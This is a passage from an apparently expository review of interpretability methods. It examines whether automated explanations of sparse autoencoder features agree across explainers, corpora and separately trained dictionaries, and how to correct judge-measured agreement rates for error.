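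Neurons show a similar pattern. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined how strongly different news topics activate neurons in a Llama model. Each topic had its own range of activations, and these ranges had limited overlap in the neurons most relevant to the topics but overlapped heavily in the least relevant ones. Two explanations of the same neuron could therefore name different topics and both be right, if they are based on different ranges.

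As a remedy, Paulo and colleagues recommend choosing examples from the whole range of activations. In their experiments, this gave significantly better scores than using only the strongest examples. It should also make explanations more comparable, because two explainers are less likely to get examples from different parts of the range. But if the number of examples is fixed, fewer come from each part, so a rare pattern could still be missing.

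The explanation a feature gets also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The paper calls this an illusion because the concept seems clear within each dataset, and it recommends testing hypotheses on several datasets. A more recent example is the Pythia feature that van der Ben and colleagues found active on diseases in three corpora and on computer viruses in code. "Disease" and "computer viruses" are competing explanations of that feature only if each is meant to cover all text.

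A feature may also have no activating examples in a corpus, in which case researchers call it dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 dead features of a Gemma model with prompts based on the features' likely effects on the output. They succeeded for 62% of the features in the residual stream (the main vector that passes from layer to layer) and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers, where the neurons are. For most of the features they activated, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. The description "never active" therefore also depends on which texts were tested.

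### What activates a feature and what it does

Input-based descriptions cover what activates a feature, and output-based descriptions cover how the feature changes what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced output-based descriptions with little compute by multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. An explainer then summarises the list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most.

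They tested each kind of description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. In the output test, they amplify the feature and two random features separately, and a judge picks which of the three resulting sets of texts fits the description. An unrelated description would pass the output test one time in three.

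Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For Gemma, combining the two kinds improved both results by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. This is good evidence that the two kinds contain different information and that many differences between them aren't mistakes.

The team then compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features, considering only descriptions that passed both tests:

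| Relation | Share | What the two descriptions have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | they match in meaning |
| Composition | 23% | they cover different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | the output-based one is a broader version of the other |
| Different | 13% | there is no clear connection |

In one example of composition, the input-based description of a feature is "references to political events and milestones", and the output-based description concerns days, weeks and months. A feature that activates on political events and promotes words for dates would fit both.

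A strict judge might report 41% agreement for these features, and a lenient one that also accepted abstraction and composition might report 87%. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so the 59% that weren't similar can't be treated as errors. The 13% with no clear connection are harder to interpret, because some of those features may really have unrelated inputs and effects, while some of the descriptions may have passed the output test by luck.

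Other work supports the distinction between inputs and effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score, which measures how well the tokens it promotes match the tokens that activate it, and an output score, which measures its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model towards a concept, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Effects can also depend on the prompt, so two output-based descriptions from different prompts can differ without either being wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites experiments in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

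### Telling complementary explanations from contradictory ones

Two explanations of a component can differ without either being wrong, depending on what each one claims. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, an explanation is right only if the component is active on exactly the texts that fit it, so if two explanations cover different texts in the test set, at most one of them can be right. But if an explanation claims only that the component is active on the texts that fit, though perhaps on others too, "mentions of Socrates" and "mentions of Los Angeles" can both be right about one feature.

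The most informative texts are those that fit one explanation but not the other. For explanations A and B, the possible results are:

| Texts that fit only A | Texts that fit only B | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | each covers part of the pattern, so join them with "or" |
| active | inactive | A covers something B misses, and B is wrong or too broad |
| inactive | active | B covers something A misses, and A is wrong or too broad |
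| inactive | inactive | test texts that fit both |

In the last case, if the feature is active on texts that fit both explanations, they should be joined with "and". For example, "plural nouns" and "algebra" could both describe a feature that is active only on plural nouns in algebra. If the feature is inactive on those texts too, both explanations are probably wrong. When one explanation is narrower than the other, no text fits only the narrower one, so the test has to rely on texts that fit only the broader one.

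Real results will be less tidy, because a feature may be active on only some of the texts in a group. Results also depend on the activation threshold. In the tennis example, "tennis courts" might pass if any activation above zero counts but fail if only the strongest activations do, so both explanations should be tested on the same corpus with the same threshold. *SAGE* builds a similar check into the explainer, which drafts several explanations for a feature, then tests and refines each one against the feature's activations.

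Combining scores can also separate partial explanations from wrong ones. Puri and colleagues use purity together with clarity, which measures whether texts written to fit a description activate the feature more than random texts do. In one of their examples, a description captures a feature's main concept but has low purity, which suggests that the feature also responds to something else. If clarity were low too, the description could simply be wrong, but low clarity alone doesn't prove this. The description "belt" had low clarity but high purity for a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", because it was close to the right concept but too vague to produce texts that activate the feature.

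Input-based and output-based descriptions need separate tests, because a feature's activations can't refute a claim about its effects. Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score tests an output-based description by changing the feature's activation and measuring how much more often the described concept appears in the model's output. Two output-based descriptions contradict each other only if they predict incompatible changes for the same prompts and amplification strength.

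Agreement between explainers can't replace these tests. *DECODE* showed experts clusters of similar explanations from several explainers. For one feature, the explainers' consensus was "careful examination of records", but an expert found several mismatches in the activating examples. For another, the consensus was "missing", but an expert searched the examples for that pattern and found few matches. Each expert marked their feature as needing revision.

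## Do separately trained dictionaries yield the same explanations?

Separately trained dictionaries yield some of the same explanations. When researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, some features appear in both and usually get similar explanations. The rest appear in only one dictionary, though many of them also have accurate explanations. Researchers identify the shared features by comparing the features' vectors, then read their explanations. Pairing features by explanation alone can make two dictionaries look nearly identical even if they share no features.

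### Pairing features by their vectors

The numbering of features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no special connection with feature 500 in another. The usual way to find a feature's counterpart is to compute the cosine between its direction (d in the formula for a sparse autoencoder) and every direction in the other dictionary. Taking the highest cosine is simple, but several features can end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment avoids this by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Suppose the cosines between two features of dictionary A and two of dictionary B are:

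| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that pairing totals 1.65 and the alternative totals 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination. In practice the two rules seldom differ much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got nearly the same sets of matched features, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

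One-to-one assignment works poorly when one dictionary divides a pattern more finely than the other. If A has a feature for plural nouns and B has one for plural animals and another for all other plurals, one of B's features has to be matched with an unrelated feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each feature a weight based on its average squared activation and splits that weight among several partners. "Plural nouns" could then give 30% of its weight to one feature and 70% to another.

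Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that similar directions don't guarantee similar activations. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, and two features with perpendicular directions can have activations that always rise and fall together. Most explanations describe what activates a feature, so two features with identical vectors can still have different explanations. They list agreement between explanations as a separate notion of similarity but don't study it.

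### Why 30% and 0.80 are not rival results

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training. They ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once on the directions d and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active. They call a feature shared if it has the same partner in both assignments, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

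Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a measure they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of F features each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/F) × max Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|

where the sum runs over the pairs (i, j) of a one-to-one assignment, and the maximum is over all such assignments. The best results came from TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. PW-MCC was 0.82 for Pythia-160M dictionaries with 16,384 features and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 65,536.

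The 30% is a share of features above a threshold, and the 0.80 is an average over all features. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the share would be 0%. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.2, the average would be almost the same, 0.68, but the share would be 60%.

Song and colleagues don't report the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.7, but we can estimate its limits from their figures. In one comparison of two Pythia dictionaries, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% were above 0.7. The average cosine was 0.82, so given the published ranges, at least about 54% were above 0.7. Even that minimum is higher than the share Paulo and Belrose found, but their rule also requires the encoder vectors to match.

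The dictionaries also differ. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get larger and as k increases. Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries have half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, a k of only 20, and settings chosen to maximize PW-MCC. High consistency is therefore possible, but 0.80 isn't typical of dictionaries.

The two papers disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU type, which penalises the total size of the activations, than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with a PW-MCC of 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. At similar sparsity, 0.3% of the ReLU features and 9.8% of the TopK features almost never recurred, though the ReLU dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations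 less well. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had more dead features, which lower the average and may explain part of the conflict.

### Do paired features get similar explanations?

Song and colleagues tested whether features with similar vectors get similar explanations. They sorted the feature pairs from two Pythia TopK dictionaries into five ranges of cosine similarity and sampled 20 pairs from each. GPT-4.1 explained each feature from the ten texts that activated it most, then rated how similar the two explanations in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 10.

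| Cosine of the vectors | Average rating | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 8.3 | 83.3% |

The trend is clear, and because the researchers chose the pairs by their vectors, the similarity of the explanations couldn't influence the pairing. Weighting each range by its share of the pairs gives an average rating of about 7.5 for the whole dictionary. But more than 90% of that figure comes from the 20 pairs sampled from the top range, which is very wide. We can't tell from the table whether a pair at 0.6 gets explanations as similar as a pair at 0.99, or whether 0.7 is a sensible threshold.

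GPT-4.1's ratings are also lenient. It gave a 9 to a pair in the top range with the explanations "function definitions in code following parameter lists before function bodies" and "opening curly braces that begin function or method bodies", although a strict judge might consider a definition and a bracket different things. GPT-4.1 also wrote both explanations, so its habits of description could raise the ratings in every range. That is unlikely to explain the trend, because it wrote and rated the explanations in all of them.

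Some pairs have matching explanations but different vectors. In one pair in the range from 0.34 to 0.58, one feature is described as mentions of the colour yellow when describing objects, and the other as the token "yellow" on its own or in colour-related phrases. The pair was rated 9, but by Paulo and Belrose's rule the features aren't shared. The explanations alone don't show whether the features are active in different contexts that neither explanation specifies, or on the same tokens despite their different directions.

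*Position* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, presented the same table as evidence of "genuine stability in the learned semantic representations". The 2026 version claims only that vector similarity tracks stability in the concepts an automated explanation pipeline produces. The weaker claim is better because the experiment compared descriptions and didn't test whether they were true.

Paulo and Belrose also scored the explanations, using detection on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. The table gives shortened versions of some of their examples, with the detection scores in brackets.

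| Cosine | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | characters embedded within a larger word (0.56) |
| 0.44 | abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | percent symbols marking proportions or rates (0.95) | a percentage symbol after a number (0.97) |
| 0.97 | adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

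The first two rows exaggerate the contrast because, for cosines below 0.7, the researchers picked pairs with a high score in the first dictionary and a low score in the second. The rows still show that a feature can have a good explanation but no counterpart in the second dictionary. Features found in more of the dictionaries had higher scores on average, but many found in only one also scored well. An explanation's absence from a second dictionary is therefore not by itself a reason to think it is wrong.

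### Dictionaries from neighbouring layers

In the first version (2024) of their paper on interpreting millions of features, Paulo and colleagues also used explanations to measure the similarity of dictionaries from different layers of one model. They reported that dictionaries from nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar. The 2025 version does not include this comparison.

The result is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves much of it unchanged. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) found that exact duplicates of features in successive layers are fairly common, probably because the residual stream carries their directions forward. But we can't tell from similar explanations whether the model passed on a direction or computed a new feature that responds to the same texts.

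Balcells and colleagues also listed random pairs of explanations from adjacent layers with the similarity of their features. One pair with a similarity of 0.646 is "brands, names, and initials" and "names starting with 'Nik'". Another, at 0.249, is "words related to negative attributes or actions" and "phrases related to the concept of efforts or actions being futile". In both pairs, one explanation is roughly a narrower version of the other, so a lenient judge might give the pairs similar ratings despite the gap in feature similarity. The researchers warn that GPT-3.5's explanations are often inaccurate and that a feature's top activating tokens can be more informative. Inconsistent explanations of neighbouring features sometimes showed that a label was wrong.

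Shared starting values can also inflate the agreement between dictionaries trained on different layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped another team match features across Gemma Scope's layers. Agreement between two of those layers is therefore weaker evidence of replication than agreement between dictionaries with different seeds.

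### Labels that give away whether a feature recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual features recur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the starting values. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

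The model Qwen3-32B wrote explanations for the features, and the kinds of explanation differed between stable and unstable features. Among explanations with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of those for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. A typical label for an unstable feature was "words ending in the substring '-el'", and a typical label for a stable one was "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations".

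The team then tested whether the explanations alone were enough to tell the groups apart. GPT-5 read 50 explanations from each group, marked only 0 or 1, and was not told what the numbers meant. It then classified 100 new explanations, 50 from each group, and got 88 right (95% confidence interval roughly 80% to 93%). Guessing would get about 50 right.

GPT-5 read explanations one at a time, so 0.88 doesn't measure agreement between dictionaries. But it does mean that any rule for selecting features by their labels can also select for stability. Suppose stable features always recur, unstable ones never do, and we ignore those in between. The true replication rate is then 52.2/(52.2 + 9.8), or 84%. If a researcher drops every feature that GPT-5 classifies as unstable from its label, and GPT-5 is right 88% of the time about both groups, the rate among the remaining features rises to 97.5%, even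 though the dictionaries haven't changed. Keeping only features with high detection scores would probably have a similar effect, because perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

The labels are less useful for deciding whether a single feature is stable. The test had equal numbers of stable and unstable features, but stable features are over five times as common in the dictionary, so under the same assumptions, only 58% of the features with unstable-looking labels would be unstable.

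Matching by text is also likely to produce more errors for unstable features. Two of the published labels are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words". An encoder would probably rate these as very similar, but no word starts with both. If many unstable features have labels built on this template, their labels will closely match labels in another dictionary even though the features themselves almost never recur.

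A control experiment shows that good explanations cannot replace comparing vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of stable features fell sharply, but explanations of these features could still get high detection scores.

Features that don't recur one by one may still recur as a group. The directions of the unstable features occupy a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable ones, and it is largely the same part in every dictionary. Each dictionary could be dividing that region along different axes. For example, one dictionary might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have

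(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the best cosine for any pair is 0.67, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. The explanations could also differ for all three features, even though the two sets can represent exactly the same vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data, but they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

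### The best of 16,384 matches

Anyone who has only the explanations has to pair features by text, and the search itself then creates agreement. Suppose that unrelated explanations have an average cosine of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is plausible for an encoder like E5. For one explanation from the first dictionary, a researcher computes the cosine with all n explanations in the second and keeps the highest. If the n cosines are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that the highest is no more than t is

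P(highest ≤ t) = Φ((t − 0.80) / 0.03)ⁿ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For n = 16,384, the expected highest value is 3.98 standard deviations above the average, or 0.80 + 3.98 × 0.03 = 0.92. It rises slowly with the size of the dictionary:

| Unrelated candidates | Expected highest cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 16,384 | 0.92 |
| 131,072 | 0.93 |
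| 34 million | 0.97 |

A threshold that looks strict for one pair is useless when searching 16,384 candidates for a match. About one unrelated pair in 2,300 has a cosine above 0.9, so each feature would have seven such candidates on average, even if the two dictionaries had nothing in common. More than 99.9% of the features would have at least one. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly helps, because with about seven candidates each, nearly every feature can be paired with a different one.

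A false match can also score higher than a true one. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, two explanations of the same Pythia feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 when only the example texts changed and 0.85 when the explainer changed. If a feature's true counterpart scores 0.89 and an unrelated candidate scores 0.92, the search returns the wrong feature.

The exact figures would change under more realistic assumptions, because cosines can't exceed 1 and many real explanations resemble each other, so they aren't independent. The problem would remain, though. If the 16,384 features had only 5,000 distinct explanations, the expected highest cosine would still be 0.91. A best match must therefore be compared with the best of the same number of unrelated candidates, not with the average of random pairs.

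Vectors are much less vulnerable to this effect. The directions in a Pythia-160M dictionary have 768 coordinates, and the cosines between random vectors of that length average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. The highest of 16,384 such cosines would be about 0.14, far below the threshold of 0.7. Real directions aren't random, so some unrelated features will be closer than that, but the margin is wide. This is a good reason to pair features by their vectors and compare the explanations afterwards, as Song and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues instead found the parcels for their human audit through a search that ranked candidates by the similarity of their descriptions.

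### Generic labels and strict wording

Generic labels add false matches that no threshold can remove. Suppose two dictionaries each have 101 features labelled "plural nouns", as many as in the collection that McCann studied. Every feature has a perfect textual match, so the apparent replication rate is 100%. But the labels don't show which features correspond. If software pairs them at random, each feature has a 1 in 101 chance of getting the right partner, so the expected number of correct pairs is one, and this is true for a group of any size.

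Inaccurate generic labels are worse still, because an explainer that falls back on one whenever it finds no pattern will do so for both dictionaries, and its failures will count as replications. The label "punctuation marks" in Paulo and Belrose's examples had a detection score of 0.49, no better than guessing. Even accurate labels may be too broad to identify a counterpart. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations couldn't distinguish a feature from others with similar directions.

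Requiring identical wording would avoid many accidental matches between specific labels but miss most true matches. Neither the two explanations about percent symbols nor the full versions of the two about adverbs of frequency would match, even though the second pair's vectors have a cosine of 0.97. Boggust and colleagues found that common prompts seldom produce the same wording twice for one feature, so even an exact copy of a dictionary, explained separately, would appear to share only a small part of the original's features.

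## How can a claim of agreement be tested before it is reported?

Before reporting that two sets of explanations agree, a researcher can test the comparison method on pairs that clearly match or clearly differ. The method's error rates on those pairs show how far to trust its other verdicts, and a short formula can use them to correct the measured agreement rate. The correction can be large. If a judge correctly identifies 90% of matches and 80% of non-matches, a measured replication rate of 30% can correspond to a true rate of about 14%.

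### Writing down what counts as a match

The researcher should fix the rule for a match before seeing any results, because the choice of whether to count a narrower description as a match can alone turn a low agreement rate into a high one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give a good example from peer review in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where they studied how often two reviewers, human or AI, make the same criticism of a scientific paper. Under their rule, two criticisms match if they find the same fault with the same part of the paper, even if they cite different evidence. For example, a complaint that Figure 2 has no error bars doesn't match a complaint about its colours.

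A rule for deciding whether two explanations match can be concrete. For a claim about extension, the rule might be that two explanations match if they apply to the same tokens in ordinary web text, and that a narrower description doesn't count as a match. A looser rule is fine for a claim that two runs found the same general topic, as long as the report uses the word "topic".

### Three sets of test pairs

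Paraphrases can serve as known matches. Van der Ben and colleagues used a language model to write three rewordings of each explanation, and these would be convenient to use. Because a model wrote them, someone should check a sample for changes of meaning.

Paraphrases are also easier to recognise than most real matches. In that study, they resembled each other much more than two explainers' descriptions of the same feature did. A threshold that suits paraphrases could therefore reject many true matches between independent explanations, so the set should also include matches of that kind. Kim and colleagues took all 70 of their known matches from separate reviews. Of these, 22 were near-paraphrases, and the other 48 made the same point with different evidence.

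Explanations of randomly paired features are easy to recognise as non-matches, and they also provide the baseline for embedding scores. A typical pair might resemble one that Song and colleagues describe, in which one feature responds to LaTeX maths symbols and the other to Go or Rust code.

Hard non-matches are explanations of similar but distinct features. One way to find them is to take the label of a feature's nearest neighbour, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did for a baseline. That study's judge scored these labels 58.5 out of 100 on average, so a score near 60 from that judge may only mean that an explanation matches about as well as a neighbour's label.

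*SAEExplainer* suggests another source of explanation pairs that can read alike but predict different things. During training, its model writes several explanations of each feature, and a second model writes texts to fit each explanation. The method then pairs the explanation whose texts activate the feature most with a plausible one whose texts activate it much less.

Neighbouring features are sometimes true duplicates, as some of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" may be. Someone therefore has to check that the two features in each hard non-match differ, preferably by finding texts that activate one but not the other.

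### A control from fly brains

Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, compared same and different pairs in biology. Their software searches the literature for what each cell type in the fruit fly brain does and summarises it briefly. They checked the summaries by measuring their embedding similarity to descriptions curated by experts.

For each of 240 cell types, the first test compared the similarity between the type's two descriptions with the average similarity between its descriptions and those of all other types. The median difference was 0.125. Every cell type's name had been replaced with "this type", because a shared name would have raised the similarity of same-type pairs. In a second test, a language model inferred what 488 cell types do from their connections and the known functions of other cells. The median difference between same-type and different-type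 pairs was 0.088.

This is much more informative than a similarity score alone, but beating an average is a weak test. Suppose a type's two descriptions have a similarity of 0.70, while comparisons with the other 239 types average 0.60 and a tenth of them exceed 0.70. The type passes easily, even though about 24 other types match it better. Some cell types also have similar functions, so a few of the "different" pairs may be near-matches. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they didn't systematically check whether similar embeddings mean matching functions.

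### Setting the threshold

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of each kind and tries three cosine thresholds, with these made-up results:

| Threshold | Known matches accepted | Random pairs accepted | Hard non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 98% | 6% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 0% | 4% |

A method's sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects. At a threshold of 0.90, sensitivity is 0.90, and specificity is 0.99 for random pairs but 0.80 for hard non-matches. Averaging the two specificities would give 0.895, which describes neither kind of pair, so the researcher should report them separately.

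The researcher should choose the threshold on one half of the pairs and measure the error rates on the other half, because a threshold tuned on a set of pairs will look better on that set than on new ones. Kim and colleagues tuned the thresholds for two text encoders on the same 164 pairs that they used to measure accuracy. Even with this advantage, the encoders classified only 77% and 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 89% to 93% for six language-model judges. Unlike the encoders, the judges also had access to the reviewed paper.

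For the main study, the team chose GPT-5.4, which accepted 61 of the 70 matches and 3 of the 94 non-matches. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.871 and its specificity 0.968.

### How an imperfect judge distorts a replication rate

A judge's matches include most of the true ones and some false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

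true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, estimates the true rate of agreement from the observed rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 reports a counterpart for 30% of features, the true rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 features, 143 would have a true counterpart. The judge would accept 129 of those and 171 of the other 857, so more than half of the reported replications would be false.

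The same judge distorts other rates as follows:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% |

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, two dictionaries with nothing in common would appear to share 20% of their features, and two identical ones would appear to differ in 10%. Lee and colleagues show that the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 67% here, and too low when the true rate is above it.

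The result depends heavily on which non-matches the researcher used to measure specificity. With the specificity of 0.99 measured on random pairs, an observed 30% would be corrected to 33% instead of 14%. If a study searches a whole dictionary for the closest explanation, nearly all of its false candidates will be close to the original explanation, so the specificity measured on hard non-matches is the better choice.

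A corrected rate also needs a confidence interval. Write q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity, p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, n for the number of pairs under study, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of known matches and non-matches. The variance of θ is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 pairs under study and a test set of 100 known matches and 100 known non-matches, the 95% interval around the 14% estimate runs from about 4% to 25%. Studying a million pairs instead would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 known non-matches. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of test pairs would give this study about three known non-matches for every known match.

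*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they were 0.60 and 0.50, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by ten percentage points, and the researcher would need a better judge.

### Do the error rates carry over?

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new pairs as on the test pairs. The share of true matches can differ between the two sets, but matches must be equally hard to recognise in both, and non-matches equally hard to reject. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length or style could violate this assumption. For example, error rates from ten-word explanations may not apply to forty-word ones.

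The best protection is to draw some of the test pairs at random from the study and have people label them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives similar advice for content moderation, because error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong. It also shows that even a small error rate matters when matches are rare. If one item in 1,000 is a true case and the labeller wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the accepted items are false.

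In Kim and colleagues' results, correction lowered the match rate between criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper from 6.0% to 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%. The rate for criticisms from two different AI models hardly changed, from 20.7% to 20.9%. The finding that AI reviewers repeat each other more than people do is therefore secure, but the exact rate for people is uncertain. The test set also contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the team acknowledges that it didn't test whether the judge's error rates apply to such pairs.

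Hard non-matches, in which the two criticisms concern the same part of the paper, were also more common in the test set (27 of 94, or 29%) than among the non-matches between human reviewers (about 9%). The corrected rate for people would be 5.8% instead of 3.4% if all three of the judge's false matches were among the hard test pairs, and 2.3% if all three were among the easy ones. Measuring the judge's error rate separately for hard and easy pairs would remove this uncertainty.

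Even a well-corrected rate doesn't show which accepted pairs are false, so a researcher who wants to study individual replicated features still has to check them one by one.

### A consensus score for three explainers

*DECODE*, a tool that helps experts find faulty explanations, measures agreement among three explainers at once. The explainers are Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The software splits each explanation into phrases, converts the phrases into vectors, and puts similar ones in the same cluster. If an explainer wrote several phrases, each gets an equal share of a total weight of 1, so that long explanations don't count for more. With N explainers, of which E_k contributed to cluster k, the scores are

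S_k = (E_k − 1)/(N − 1) × (total weight of the phrases in cluster k)

consensus = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / N

Suppose one explainer writes "legal citations" and "missing text", a second writes "references to court cases", and a third writes "punctuation". The first explainer's phrases have a weight of 0.5 each, and the others have a weight of 1. If the software clusters "legal citations" with "references to court cases", the cluster's total weight is 1.5, from two of the three explainers, and its score is 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75. The other phrases stand alone and score 0, so the consensus is 0.75/3 = 0.25.

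The consensus scale is strict, giving only 0.33 when two explainers write the same single phrase and the third writes something unrelated. The clusters depend on embeddings, so phrases on the same topic may end up in the same cluster even if they contradict each other. As with other similarity measures, the natural baseline is the score for three explanations taken from different features.

### What three experts found

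Three interpretability researchers each used *DECODE* for about two hours on the 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Each assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining features. Depending on the researcher, 45% to 51% of the features were classified as well explained. The most common problem was that a feature's activating examples had no coherent pattern, which a better explainer couldn't fix.

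*DECODE* measured accuracy by having a language model and one of its authors label 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
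| One expert, hand-assigned labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Combining experts helped mainly by replacing the classifier's labels with hand-assigned ones, which produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added only 9. The three experts' combined labels did no better than a single expert's hand-assigned labels, although the latter cover fewer features. The study is therefore better evidence for inspecting features by hand than for seeking consensus. All the experts had access to the consensus clusters, so the comparison also can't show how much the clusters helped.

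Reading the clusters before the activating examples may have misled one expert. This expert first rejected the consensus label "missing", then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed their verdict on two other labels in the same way. The other two experts looked at the examples first and made no such reversals. This is weak evidence from three people, but looking at the examples first takes no extra work.

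### Explainers can share a bias

Explainers may agree because they make the same mistake. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, points out that several explanation methods can pick out the same irrelevant background noise. It adds that measuring similarity doesn't test whether the agreement exceeds chance.

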